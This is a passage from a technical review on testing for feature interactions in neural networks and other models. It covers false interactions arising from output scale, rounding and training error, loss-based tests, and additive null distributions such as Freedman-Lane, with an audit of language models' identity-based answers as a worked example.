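| Positive control, expected count | 0 | 60 | 170 | 50 |
| Positive control, transformed | 1.22 | 15.54 | 26.08 | −3.8 |

The transform makes large counts less variable, which suits training with squared error, but it also compresses them. To predict the additive counts correctly, the network has to learn an interaction of −10.5 on the transformed scale. If its output were additive on that scale, it would reach 38.85 with both motifs, which corresponds to 377 counts and an interaction of +177. Even a network that learned −10 instead of −10.5 would predict about 208 counts, a false interaction of about 8.

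In the positive control, the interaction changes sign. Computing the contrast from the network's raw output would make the motifs appear to weaken each other in both datasets, and more strongly in the one without an interaction. Finkelstein and colleagues avoided this error by scoring in counts, and they note that transforming counts before training is standard practice in genomics.

Binary labels raise the same problem. Suppose the log-odds of a positive label are −4 with neither feature, −2 with either one and 0 with both. The log-odds are additive, but the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, which gives a contrast of 0.28. The interaction between ELF1 and SIX5 in the earlier DNA simulations also depends on the scale. Every sequence in those simulations contained one or both motifs, so log-odds that rise by a fixed amount per motif can separate the classes perfectly. A network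 could therefore solve the task with additive log-odds, and the two motifs would then interact only on the probability scale.

### Interactions created by rounding

Real questionnaire answers are whole numbers, so Rahul and colleagues also rounded some of their semi-synthetic answers to the categories of a Likert scale, such as 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). In their example, a person's hidden score is 2.2, and two attributes add 0.2 each. The score rounds to 2 with neither attribute (2.2) or only one (2.4), but to 3 with both (2.6). The contrast is therefore 0 for the hidden scores but 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 1 for the rounded answers.

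Noise reduces this effect because it blurs the point at which an answer changes. If the hidden scores in the example also vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, the contrast of the average answers falls to about 0.002. Noise does not so easily remove the effect of the ends of the scale. For hidden scores of 4, 5, 5 and 6, the highest possible answer is 5, so the contrast is 5 − 5 − 5 + 4 = −1.

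In the rounded datasets, between 660 and 724 of the 738 subgroups departed from additivity at least slightly, but most departures were far too small to detect. Rahul and colleagues counted a subgroup as truly interacting if rounding alone was expected to give it a standardized score of at least 2 on their test. About three subgroups per dataset met this criterion. The number varied with the language model that supplied the original answers, from one for Gemma 4 E4B to between five and eight for Ministral 8B.

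The choice of cutoff changes the measured error rate of the same test on the same data. If every reported subgroup counts as false, Rahul and colleagues' test produced at least one false positive in 40% of the datasets. The figure is 20% with a cutoff of 2 and 12.7% with a cutoff of 1. They report both the 40% and the 20% because their preregistration, read literally, requires the 40%.

### Disputed truth labels

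Even a simulation with an explicit formula can have questionable truth labels. Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten functions, F1 to F10, which have since become a common benchmark. Gao and Sun follow DIAMOND's benchmark in counting two features as a true pair if they appear in the same term of the formula, however weak their interaction. This gives 104 true pairs. Gao and Sun computed the strength of each interaction from the formula and found that 40 of them move the output by less than 2% of its standard deviation.

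Of these 40 pairs, 38 come from terms with more than two features. If a formula contains the product x1x2x3x4x5, for example, all ten pairs among the five features count as true interactions. When every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, each pair's interaction, averaged over the other three features, has a standard deviation of only about 0.01. That is 1% of the function's spread if the whole function has a standard deviation of 1. The label is defensible because the five features do interact as a group, but a method that tests averaged pairs has almost no effect to detect.

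The remaining two pairs do not interact, because their terms are additive over the range of the features. For example, |a + b| equals a + b if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, but it is not additive if they can be negative. A truth label therefore has to be based on both the formula and the range of its inputs.

Gao and Sun benefit from the stricter labels because their own selection method ignores interactions below the same 2%. On average, it finds 62% to 66% of all true pairs, depending on the model, but 91% to 100% of the 64 stronger ones. With the limit at 1%, it finds 76% to 81%. The two additive pairs are errors in the labels under any limit. For the other 38, reporting the results for several limits is fairest.

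Correlated features can also make the label "non-interacting" disputable. If x0 and x1 interact and x2 is nearly a copy of x0, x1 and x2 are labeled non-interacting, even though a network may use an interaction between them.

### What to state about a simulation

A description of interaction-free data should include at least the five items in this table, which is filled in for the simulation by Finkelstein and colleagues.

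| Item | GATA1 and TAL1 simulation |
|---|---|
| Generating function | Poisson counts with mean 100q, where q sums the binding probabilities of both motifs |
| Output scale | Additive in counts; training on Anscombe-transformed counts |
| Feature correlations | None between the planted motifs, since all four combinations are equally frequent |
| Main-effect sizes | About 100 counts for each strong motif |
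| Matching positive control | The same sequences with mean 60q^(3/2) |

The generating function should include the noise and the range of every feature. A series of positive controls with progressively weaker interactions is more informative than a single control, because a method that detects a large interaction across thousands of sequences may still miss a weak one. The interaction in the ideal case above is large, at 50 counts, compared with a standard deviation of 13 for the Poisson noise in a sequence with both motifs.

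A positive control can also differ from its negative control in more than the interaction. Gao and Sun's three product terms raise the variance of the noise-free output from about 1.2 to 5.0 but leave the noise unchanged, so a model has a much stronger signal to learn from. Increasing the noise in proportion would preserve the signal-to-noise ratio but make the main effects harder to learn than in the negative control.

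## What networks report when trained on data without interactions

Finkelstein and colleagues trained 45 networks on the additive labels of their GATA1 and TAL1 simulation, and all 45 showed significantly larger interactions than a shuffle null. The study, presented at ICML workshops in 2020, is short and uses small networks, but it examines closely how a network acquires an interaction that its data lack, and it proposes a test for such cases.

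### Forty-five networks on additive data

Of the 100,000 simulated sequences, 40,000 were for training, 10,000 for deciding when to stop training, and 50,000 for testing.

The networks were convolutional, meaning they slide small pattern detectors, called filters, along the sequence. The first architecture had four layers of 15 filters, each seven positions wide. It averaged each filter's output over the sequence and passed the averages through two ordinary layers of 50 units. The second replaced those two layers with three layers of 30 units. The third made the same change and also used five filter layers, with filters five positions wide. Finkelstein and colleagues trained each architecture with every combination of three strengths of a penalty on large weights and five random seeds, or 45 networks per dataset.

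All of the networks reached a mean squared error of around 1.8 on the test sequences. This must be the error on the Anscombe-transformed counts, because Poisson noise alone would give a mean squared error of about 100 on raw counts when the expected count is 100. On the transformed scale, noise contributes about 1, and the remaining 0.8 corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.9, or about 9 counts when the expected count is 100 and 13 when it is 200.

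The shuffle null came from earlier work on DNA networks. Finkelstein and colleagues shuffled each test sequence, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs, then computed the contrast I at the positions where the motifs had been. In all 45 networks, the 7,971 real motif pairs had significantly larger interactions than the shuffled sequences. A biologist relying on this comparison would have reported an interaction between GATA1 and TAL1 from any of them. Permutation nulls can fail in the same way on human genetic data, where *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* found that two existing ones severely underestimated the scores of non-interacting pairs.

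### How errors in prediction become interactions

An interaction score combines four predictions and therefore also their errors. Let e be a prediction minus the correct output. Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter (2026), in *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions*, write the error in the score as

e(both) − e(A only) − e(B only) + e(neither).

If the data contain no interaction, this sum is the whole score. An error common to all four predictions cancels, but other errors may not. If the errors were independent, and were typically 13 counts for the sequence with both motifs, 9 for each sequence with one motif and almost none for the sequence with neither, the typical false interaction would be about 18 counts. The four sequences are nearly identical, so their errors are not independent, and 18 counts is only a rough guide to the size of the false interaction an accurate network can produce.

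These errors grow with the main effects. Suppose a network's joint effect falls 10% short of the sum of its main effects. The false interaction is −20 counts if the main effects add up to 200, but −0.4 if they add up to 4, as they might at two arbitrary positions in a shuffled sequence. Finkelstein and colleagues found the largest interactions in pairs whose main effects added up to about 200 counts, the value for two strong motifs. Shuffling destroys the motifs and therefore removes their main effects.

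The output scale contributes to this pattern. The slope of the transform 2√(x + 3/8) is 1/√(x + 3/8), so an error of 0.1 on the transformed scale is about 0.06 counts near zero, 1.0 at 100 counts and 1.4 at 200. A network that is equally accurate everywhere on the transformed scale therefore makes larger count errors where the motifs are strong. It must also learn an interaction on the transformed scale (−10.5 in the ideal case above), and any error in learning it appears as a false interaction in counts.

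In the first set of networks, the largest false interactions in counts were consistently negative, so these networks had learned this interaction too strongly. One might expect them to learn it too weakly, but they would then overpredict sequences with both motifs, and the false interactions would be positive.

The ends of the sequence caused some of the false interactions. The first set of networks used "valid" padding, a common default that applies a filter only where it fits entirely inside the sequence. Suppose a filter is ten positions wide, its first six positions match a motif, and its last four have weights near zero. If the motif occupies the last six letters of the sequence, the filter would have to extend four letters past the end to line up with it, which valid padding does not allow. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the networks compensated by combining several filters,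 which created interactions between motifs. The false interactions were indeed strongest when a motif lay near an end. The averaging step may add to the problem, because in the first architecture the first letter of a sequence influences only one of the 76 positions that remain after four filter layers, while a letter in the middle influences 25.

With "same" padding, the network adds zeros at both ends so the filters can also cover the edges. Finkelstein and colleagues trained another 90 networks this way and computed the labels by the same rule. The strongest interactions no longer clustered at the ends. The average interaction, which had been negative in 43 of the 45 networks, now varied in sign. But all 45 networks trained on additive data still exceeded the shuffle null, so the choice of padding explains only part of the false interactions.

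### Incomplete training and overfitting

Less accurate networks had larger false interactions. Across the 45 networks with "valid" padding, the rank correlation between test error and average interaction size was 0.78, and with "same" padding it was 0.40. In the positive control, the correlations were −0.19 and almost exactly 0, respectively. Finkelstein and colleagues take this as a sign that training had often stopped at a poor solution. The correlation is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because larger prediction errors tend to produce larger errors in the contrast, whatever their cause. In the positive control, the real interaction accounts for most of the score and hides this relation.

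Gijsen and colleagues trained flow-matching models, which generate samples by gradually transforming random noise, on a simulator of the light signal that wearable sensors use to measure the pulse. The signal depended on the melanin and blood volume in the skin. The error in their main effects had largely levelled off after 10,000 training steps, but the error in their interaction took at least ten times as long, even for conditions in the training data. The interaction made up only 0.3% of the signal's squared variation, so learning it accurately reduced the loss very little.

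Gijsen and colleagues also made a version of the same simulator in which they removed the interaction exactly and left both main effects unchanged. They tested the models on two corners of the range of conditions that they had kept out of training, and the models still produced interactions. The part of these interactions that did not resemble the original one was 19% as large as the original in one corner and 8% in the other. The simulator's outputs contain no random noise, so noisy labels cannot explain these values. The models had to extrapolate to these corners, and their extrapolations were not additive.

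Where labels are noisy, networks also fit the noise through interactions. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 features and purely random labels. They then fitted decision trees of increasing depth to each network's output to separate main effects from interactions of two or more features. The networks had learned spurious effects, including high-order interactions. Many interactions are available to fit noise, since 25 features form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. In another experiment, the labels contained only the main effects of two features plus noise, but networks with little dropout overfitted heavily through high-order interactions.

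Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. If it zeroes each input with probability p, all k features of an interaction remain with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.5, a single feature remains half of the time and a pair a quarter of the time, so the network learns interactions more slowly than main effects. This suppresses false interactions but also shrinks real ones. Lengerich and colleagues prove that more training data does not remove this bias for dropout on the inputs.

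The DNA networks also show signs of overfitting. Finkelstein and colleagues found that the interactions consistently helped more on training sequences than on test sequences. Their test builds on the idea that an interaction that exists only because the network fitted noise should not help on new data.

### Subtracting the interaction

The test removes the interaction from a prediction and checks whether the prediction gets worse. By the definition of I,

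f(both) − I = f(A only) + f(B only) − f(neither),

which is what the network would predict if its own separate effects simply added up. In the earlier example with a contrast of 3, the network outputs 20 with both features, and subtracting the interaction gives 17. If the correct value is 20, the interaction reduces the squared error from 9 to 0. If it is 17, the interaction raises the error from 0 to 9.

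Finkelstein and colleagues computed the loss with and without the interaction for each of the 7,971 test pairs. In the negative control with "valid" padding, removing the interaction often lowered the average loss, even though the interactions were large. They then used two significance tests. The paired Wilcoxon test ranks the per-sequence changes in loss by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. The unpaired Mann-Whitney test compares the two sets of losses without matching them by sequence and checks whether losses tend to be higher without the interaction.

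They also tried an empirical null for the loss. They removed the interaction between two random positions in each real sequence and compared the resulting change in loss with the change for the motif pairs. The table shows how many of the 45 negative-control networks each method wrongly flagged at the 5% level.

| Comparison | "Valid" padding | "Same" padding |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction size, motifs against shuffled sequences | 45 | 45 |
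| Loss with and without the interaction, paired | 1 | 19 |
| Change in loss, motifs against random positions | 0 | 14 |
| Loss with and without the interaction, unpaired | 0 | 0 |

The paired test correctly detected no interaction in 44 of 45 networks with "valid" padding, but in only 26 of 45 with "same" padding. The unpaired test detected no interaction in any of them. All three loss-based methods detected the interaction in every network trained on the positive control, so they are clearly better than the comparison of sizes on these data.

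### When a false interaction lowers the loss

If the interactions had no effect on the loss, about two of the 45 networks should fail by chance at the 5% level. But 19 failed, because an interaction can correct a mistake in the main effects. Suppose the correct counts are 0, 100, 100 and 200, but the network predicts 0, 110, 110 and 200. Its interaction is 200 − 110 − 110 + 0 = −20. Removing this interaction changes the correct prediction of 200 to 220 and raises the squared error from 0 to 400. The interaction therefore helps on every new sequence of this kind, even though the data contain no interaction.

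Finkelstein and colleagues found evidence of this in all the networks that failed the paired test. When a network overestimated a pair's main effects, the pair's interaction tended to be lower, which brought the joint prediction closer to the truth. Held-out data cannot reveal this error, because the wrong main effects are part of the network and recur in every sample. The paired test shows that an interaction improves one network's predictions. To conclude that the data contain the interaction, one also has to know that the main effects are right.

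The random positions fail as a null for a similar reason. Two random positions rarely contain motifs, so they have hardly any main effects to correct, and removing their interaction changes little.

Methods that don't use neural networks also report false interactions when they fit main effects poorly. *Benchmarking Statistical Methods for Environmental Chemical Mixtures* compared two regression methods for selecting interacting pairs of chemicals, using simulated data without interactions. The methods wrongly selected 8.0% and 10.5% of the pairs when the main effects were linear, and 14.6% and 15.0% when they were nonlinear.

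The loss-based test can also reject a real interaction. Suppose the correct counts are 0 with neither motif, 100 with either motif alone and 205 with both, which is an interaction of 5. A network that predicts 215 for both motifs and the correct count for the other cases has an interaction of 15. Its error for both motifs is 10 with the interaction and 5 without it, so removing the interaction improves the loss. The test can confirm an interaction only if the network has learned it fairly accurately.

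### How sensitive the unpaired test is

The unpaired test made no mistakes on these data, but that may be because it is insensitive. A count that happens to be far from its expected value produces a large loss with or without the interaction. The paired test cancels most of this variation by comparing each sequence with itself. The unpaired test treats the two sets of losses as if they came from different sequences, so the variation hides a small but consistent improvement. For the one network with "valid" padding that failed the paired test, the median improvement was 0.0009. The p-value was 0.011 in the paired test and above 0.3 in the unpaired test.

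As a rough calculation, suppose the expected count is 200, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the transformed scale, and the network's predictions are exactly right when they include the interaction. With 7,971 pairs, removing the interaction has a significant effect in the paired test if the interaction is at least about 0.5 counts, compared with about 3 counts in the unpaired test. The positive control's interaction is about 50 counts in the ideal case, far above both limits, so the experiment does not show how often the unpaired test would miss a real interaction of one or two counts.

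The limit of 3 counts also protects the unpaired test from false interactions that correct the main effects, but it falls as the sample grows. With 100 times as many pairs, the limit would be about 1 count, and the test would flag a false interaction of 2 counts that improves the predictions. The test nearly flagged false interactions with "same" padding, when Finkelstein and colleagues pooled the losses of the 19 networks that had failed the paired test. The unpaired p-value was 0.062, just above the threshold, while the paired p-value was below 10⁻⁴⁷. The unpaired test in effect requires a minimum improvement in loss, but this minimum depends on the sample size, when it should depend on how large an effect matters in the application.

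Finkelstein and colleagues warn that the perfect result may not generalise to other simulations. They recommend training several architectures and checking whether the interaction improves the loss in all of them. On their data, this rule works even with the paired test, since all 45 networks passed in the positive control but only 1 or 19 did in the negative control. But the 45 networks in each group were trained on the same sequences and labels, so they amount to repeated measurements of one negative control. A different additive function might lead every architecture to the same mistake. The networks already shared a mistake in the signs of the interactions, where 43 of the 45 with "valid" padding wrongly gave a negative average.

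They also suggest that choosing the most accurate networks may reduce false interactions, but this does not always work. Gijsen and colleagues trained models to predict how cells respond when two genes are activated together. For gene pairs outside the training data, the error in the interaction began to rise after about 30,000 steps, while the overall error kept falling until about 50,000. The version with the lowest overall error therefore had a larger interaction error than earlier versions.

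### Later work on interactions and held-out loss

In later results, too, the size of an interaction was a poor guide to its value for prediction. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, measured interactions by taking two data points, swapping one feature between them, and computing the contrast from the four resulting outputs. Adding the average square of this contrast to the training loss penalizes interactions. On a dataset of California house prices, a weak penalty reduced the measured interaction by 91% but raised the test error only from 0.370 to 0.378. On a small wine dataset, a stronger penalty lowered the test error from 0.480 to 0.454. Across 20 runs on four datasets, the average rank correlation between the size of a feature's interactions before the penalty took effect and their size at the end was only 0.25.

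The datasets were real, so nobody knows which of the removed interactions were false, and the networks were small. But the method has an advantage over subtracting an interaction from a finished network, because the network can correct its main effects during training as the interactions shrink. In the example with predictions of 0, 110, 110 and 200, a penalized network could move to 0, 100, 100 and 200 without losing accuracy. Subtraction leaves the main effects at 110 and makes the interaction seem necessary.

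Refitting does not solve the problem if the additive part of the model remains inaccurate. For example, Gao and Sun tested FAST, which adds pair terms to an additive model, and used validation loss to choose the number of pairs, up to a maximum of 20. On their positive control, with 50 features and three real interactions, this procedure chose 20 pairs in every run, so at least 17 were false. As noted above, most of these pair terms fitted leftover curvature in a main effect, so they improved the loss in the same way as the false interactions in the DNA networks.

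*iLOCO* (2025) also measures interactions through prediction error, but it leaves out features instead of subtracting an interaction. One version trains models without the first feature, without the second and without both, and compares their errors with that of the full model. iLOCO provides confidence intervals that don't assume a particular data distribution, but Gao and Sun found that it too falsely reported interacting pairs on additive data. Separately trained models differ slightly even when the missing features are irrelevant, so the contrast between the four losses is rarely zero. With enough test data, even a small contrast becomes statistically significant.

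## Building a null distribution that keeps the main effects

In the DNA networks, the false interactions were largest where the main effects were largest. A null distribution can reproduce errors that large only if the null data contain main effects as large as the original ones. Null data for an interaction score should therefore keep every main effect, the correlations between features, and the noise, and omit only the interactions.

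### Why a shuffle null tests whether the features matter

Shuffling the labels produces data that follow the model f(x) = c, in which no feature has any effect. An additive null follows the model

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + … + gp(xp),

where gj is the main effect of feature j. The constant model is the special case in which every gj is zero. A small p-value from a shuffle null is evidence against the constant model, so it shows that some features matter, but they may matter through main effects alone.

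Rahul and colleagues studied how this affects audits of language models. These audits usually compute an excess, which is the distance of a subgroup's mean answers from a reference point minus the larger of the two distances for its separate attributes. For the Muslim woman in the earlier example, the excess is 5 − 4 = 1, even though the effects only add. Rahul and colleagues built a shuffle null by giving each fictional person's identity labels to someone else and leaving the answers in place. The shuffled data contain no systematic shifts, so their excess is only sampling noise, and the excess of 1 in the real data is much larger.

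They also prove when additive effects produce a positive excess. If u and v are the shifts caused by the two attributes, the excess is positive exactly when

u·v > −½ min(|u|², |v|²).

For shifts of equal length, the excess is positive at any angle below 120°, so it is negative only if the attributes shift the answers in largely opposite directions. In simulated answers without interactions, the excess was positive for 75.5% of subgroups on nine questionnaire scales and for 89.5% on the individual questions.

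Geneticists ran into the same problem earlier. Edwards, Turner and colleagues (2010) point out in *A General Framework for Formal Tests of Interaction after Exhaustive Search Methods* that multifactor dimensionality reduction, a method for finding interacting genetic variants, originally could not distinguish true interactions from independent main effects. *AprioriGWAS, a New Pattern Mining Strategy for Detecting Genetic Variants* cites earlier work showing that ordinary permutation is invalid for testing interactions between genes.

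A shuffle null can also hide real interactions. Suppose A and B are each present in half of the rows, independently of each other, with main effects of 4 and 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The main effects contribute 4²/4 + 3²/4 = 6.25 to the variance of the labels. Shuffling breaks the link between this variance and the features, so it acts as noise and raises the noise variance from 1 to 7.25. If one estimates the contrast I from the four group means, the shuffle null is √7.25, or about 2.7, times too wide. The main effects don't bias this estimate, so the shuffle null is too cautious here. The expected excess, however, rises with the main effects, so the shuffle null produces false positives for that score.

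### Friedman and Popescu's refit null

In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu proposed an additive null that works for any interaction score:

1. Fit an additive model F to the real data.
2. Compute each row's residual, which is its label minus the prediction of F.
3. Permute the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions of F to get new labels. Leave the features unchanged.
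4. Train the full model on the new labels, with exactly the procedure that produced the original model.
5. Compute the interaction scores of the new model.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 B times, and compare each original score with its B null scores.

Suppose F predicts 14 for one row and 10 for another, and their labels are 15.2 and 9.5. The residuals are 1.2 and −0.5. Swapping the residuals gives new labels of 13.5 and 11.2.

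If the real data contain an interaction, F cannot represent it, so it ends up in the residuals. Permuting the residuals scatters the interaction over all rows, where it only adds noise.

For labels of −1 and 1, Friedman and Popescu draw each new label at random, with the probability of a 1 set to (1 + F(x))/2, cut off at 0 and 1. A study of breast cancer risk, *Assessing interactions between the associations of common genetic susceptibility variants, reproductive history*, used the same idea to test 72 interactions between genetic variants and other risk factors. The researchers fitted logistic regressions with only main effects and drew 10,000 artificial sets of case and control labels from them. The resulting p-values agreed to two decimal places with those of a standard permutation test. The choice of null probably mattered little here because the test statistic already accounted for the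 main effects by comparing a regression containing the interaction with one containing only main effects.

Because the features stay in place, the null data preserve the correlations between them. If those correlations lead a model to represent a curved main effect as an interaction, the refitted models tend to do the same, which raises the null scores too. The false interaction then no longer stands out from the null, but neither does a real one of similar size. For tree models, Friedman and Popescu therefore also suggest adding an incentive for trees to split repeatedly on the same variable, which discourages such false interactions and can make the test more sensitive to real ones.

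Step 1 requires an additive model. Friedman and Popescu get one by allowing each tree only a single split. Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, object that this restriction does not work for other types of model. But networks can have additive versions too. *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* uses a network with a layer that represents each gene, followed by layers that combine the genes. Replacing the later layers with a single linear layer leaves only the main effects of the genes. The researchers train this smaller network on the real data and permute its residuals to create the null data. Friedman and Popescu also note that the additive model need not be the same type as the full model.

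### The Freedman-Lane null

In 1983, David Freedman and David Lane proposed a test for linear regression that creates null labels in almost the same way. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes how it creates them. For an interaction test, the steps are:

1. Regress the labels on the main effects, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
2. Permute the residuals or flip the sign of each one at random, then add them back to the fitted values.
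3. Repeat the regression on the new labels and recompute the interaction score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain the null distribution.

Step 3 repeats the regression so that the null fits absorb some of the noise in the same way the original fit did. Repeating it takes little compute. According to *Permutation testing in high-dimensional linear models* (2020), a test of this kind is often feasible even with many millions of permutations.

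The labels can also be the outputs of a trained network. The test then shows whether those outputs contain an interaction, and it requires no retraining. Testing whether the training data contain an interaction does require retraining, as in Friedman and Popescu's step 4, because the null distribution has to include the errors that training introduces.

Permuting the residuals assumes that their distribution is the same in every row. Suppose half the rows are counts with a mean of 100 and the other half have a mean of 4. With Poisson noise, the standard deviations are 10 and 2, but permuting gives both halves a standard deviation of about 7.2. The null is then too narrow for interactions among the large counts and too wide among the small ones. Flipping signs avoids this problem because each row keeps the size of its own residual. It instead assumes that the residuals are independent and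 symmetric around zero. Small counts violate the symmetry because they can rise far above their mean but cannot fall below zero.

The test is approximate because the residuals only estimate the noise. *Global quantile regression* (2023) cites comparisons of several approximate permutation methods in which the Freedman-Lane procedure came closest to the stated error rate. *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (2017) reports that Freedman and Lane advised against using the procedure when a covariate has large outliers or is almost collinear with the variable under test.

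### When the additive fit is poor

Both procedures treat whatever the additive model misses as noise. Suppose y = x1² plus noise, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation r = 0.9, and the additive model contains only straight lines. No straight line captures any of x1², so all of it goes into the residuals. The product x1x2 can explain 2r²/(1 + r²), or about 90%, of the variance of x1². A full model that regresses y on x1, x2 and x1x2 therefore finds a large interaction in the real data. In the null data, the permuted residuals have no link to the features, so the x1² effect is gone and the null scores stay near zero. The test then reports an interaction even though the data are additive. If the additive model can fit curves, x1² remains in the null labels, and the regressions on null data show the same false interaction.

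An additive model that is too flexible makes the residuals too small. A least-squares fit with d parameters and n rows leaves a fraction 1 − d/n of the noise variance in the residuals. With 48 parameters and 10,000 rows, the residuals lose only 0.5% of that variance. With half as many parameters as rows, the null data would have only half the real noise variance, and the null scores would usually be too small. Residuals from held-out rows do not shrink this way.

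The additive model can also omit a relevant variable. Rahul and colleagues placed each fictional person in one of 50 everyday scenes, and the scenes affected the answers more than identity did. Leaving the scenes out of the additive model raised the family-wise error rate to as much as 23.5% for one language model. Including them brought the rate back to near 5%.

### The identity audit

Rahul and colleagues used the Freedman-Lane null to audit 14 language models. They described fictional people by six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status, religion, and caste or community. Each model answered 82 questionnaire items about every person. The researchers tested all 738 pairs of attribute values that had at least 50 people, apart from pairs of caste and religion, which were linked by design.

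Their score for each pair, the additive residual distance, is the length of the average residual vector for everyone with both attribute values. In a balanced design with two attributes, this equals the length of the pair's departure from additivity. They created 2,000 null datasets by flipping signs and recomputed the score for all 738 pairs in each. Since small subgroups have noisier averages, they standardized each pair's score by the mean and standard deviation of its observed and null values. A pair is significant if, in at least 95% of the null datasets, its standardized score exceeds the largest standardized score of any pair. This rule is meant to keep the family-wise error rate at 5%. In 22 tests on simulated answers without interactions, with 500 datasets each, the actual rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%.

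They then compared scores and nulls on 150 other datasets without interactions. They added interactions one residual standard deviation in size to measure recall, the share of real interactions that a test finds. Precision is the share of reported pairs that truly interact.

| Score and null | Datasets with a false positive | False pairs per dataset | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, shuffle | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 0.06 |
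| Excess, Freedman-Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| Additive residual distance, Freedman-Lane | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 0.99 |

The Freedman-Lane null keeps the main effects that make the excess positive, so the null values have the same bias as the observed ones. This almost eliminates the false positives but does not improve recall, because the excess still measures distance from the population mean, and an interaction may hardly change that distance.

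Suppose the additive effects move a subgroup five points from the mean, and an interaction moves it another 1.5 points. The distance from the mean rises to 6.5 if the interaction points in the same direction as the additive shift, but only to √(5² + 1.5²), or about 5.2, if it is at a right angle. The additive residual distance is 1.5 in both cases. In the simulations, the excess detected 93% of interactions of 0.8 standard deviations along the additive shift but only 35% of those at a right angle to it. The additive residual distance detected 90% and 97%, respectively. With nine questionnaire scales, most directions are close to a right angle to the additive shift.

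Rahul and colleagues also tried comparing the subgroup's distance from the mean with its additive prediction's distance. This also kept false positives low, but it detected only 37.6% of the interactions. In the example with the right angle, the difference between the two distances is again only 0.2.

The recall of 84.4% somewhat overstates the test's sensitivity, because the added interactions copied a pattern that the same test had found in real answers. When an interaction affected only one questionnaire item, recall fell to 53.1%, because the score combines all items and dilutes a change in any one of them. A separate regression for each item found 97.1% of these interactions, but only about half of the pairs it reported were real.

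#### Results on real answers

In the answers of the 13 open models, the additive residual distance flagged an average of 22 pairs (3.0%). The excess with a shuffle null flagged 52, but only about nine of these were also flagged by the additive residual distance. Gender identity with sexual orientation was the strongest combination of attributes in every model.

These results depend on one another. The additive null removes all interactions at once, so it cannot reproduce the effect of one strong interaction on neighbouring pairs. When Rahul and colleagues added the pair "transgender person and queer" to the additive model, "man and queer" remained significant in only 4 of the 12 models that had flagged it. Only about half the flagged pairs were significant again in a new sample of fictional people.

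As a more direct check, they changed two labels in otherwise identical descriptions and computed the two-by-two contrast. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in all 13 models. It was about five times as large as a reference contrast between neighbouring age and class levels, where they expected little interaction. They used the same method to test caste and class, a combination with too few people in the main sample, and found an interaction in 12 models. The direction of an interaction was less stable. The models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender people than the separate effects of the two labels would predict, but this effect weakened or disappeared in most models when the prompts were reworded.

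#### Weaker error control on rounded answers

When the largest interactions created by rounding count as real, the additive residual distance produced false positives in 20% of datasets with the rounded answers described earlier, compared with 73% to 99% for three published alternatives. The excess with the Freedman-Lane null produced false positives in only 5.3% of datasets, but it detected only 5.2% of added interactions of one standard deviation, compared with 29.5% for the additive residual distance.

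To find the cause, Rahul and colleagues kept the noise of the rounded answers but made the expected answers exactly additive. The error rate fell to 4.7% across 2,600 datasets. The discrete noise therefore did not cause the test's extra findings, which are interactions that exist on the answer scale. They are still false positives for claims about the hidden scores, so Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming individual pairs with a model for ordered categories.

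### The cost of refitting

The audit could use 2,000 null datasets because each needed only a new linear regression. A refit null for a network requires training a new network for each null dataset, and the number of refits depends on how one corrects for multiple tests.

The earlier estimate of 63,000 refits by Gao and Sun assumes the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the tests. To keep k of m pairs at the 5% level, it requires k p-values no larger than

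0.05k/(m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

For 1,225 pairs, c is about 7.69, so keeping three pairs requires p-values of at most 0.15/(1,225 × 7.69), or about 0.000016. Since B refits cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), B has to be about 63,000. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure omits c, so it would need only about 8,200 refits, which would take 16 hours instead of five days. However, its guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence.

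Gao and Sun ran the H² test with 100 refits on 440 simulated datasets, and it kept no pair in any of them. This was almost inevitable because the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. With 435 or 1,225 pairs, that value fails the correction even if every pair reaches it, and with 45 pairs, it passes only if at least 40 reach it.

They then computed p-values from a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of each pair's null scores. These p-values can be arbitrarily small, but they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. On additive data with 50 features, the test now reported pairs in every run. In the positive control with 50 features, it found all three real interactions but reported 74 pairs on average, so about 96% of the reported pairs were false.

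Most of the false pairs consisted of two irrelevant features. Their H² is high in some fits and low in others, and a normal curve describes it poorly. A list of 74 pairs corresponds to a cutoff about 3.4 standard deviations above the null mean. A normal curve puts about one score in 2,500 above that cutoff, whereas an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, would put about one in 78 there, or 16 of the 1,225 pairs.

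A refit null can need fewer than 63,000 refits if pairs don't each get their own p-value from the ranks of their null scores. The rule in the identity audit instead compares every pair with the largest standardized score in each null dataset, so its p-values already account for the number of pairs. In principle, 19 null datasets are enough for a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05, whether there are 45 pairs or 1,225. In practice, more are needed to estimate each pair's mean and standard deviation and to stabilize the threshold. The breast cancer study used a version of this rule, and the gene network study evaluated one in simulations.

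The rule controls the family-wise error rate, which is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate, so it may miss weaker interactions. It would also work poorly with H², because the irregular scores of irrelevant pairs would raise the threshold for all other pairs.

### A test without refits

Welchowski and Edelmann avoid refitting by comparing a finished model f with a version g that lacks the interactions under test. To test whether feature j interacts with any other feature, g adds two averages: the mean prediction with j fixed at its value, and the mean prediction with all other features fixed at theirs. If j does not interact, f and g differ only by a constant. The test statistic is based on the interaction difference

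Var(f) − Var(g) = Cov(f + g, f − g).

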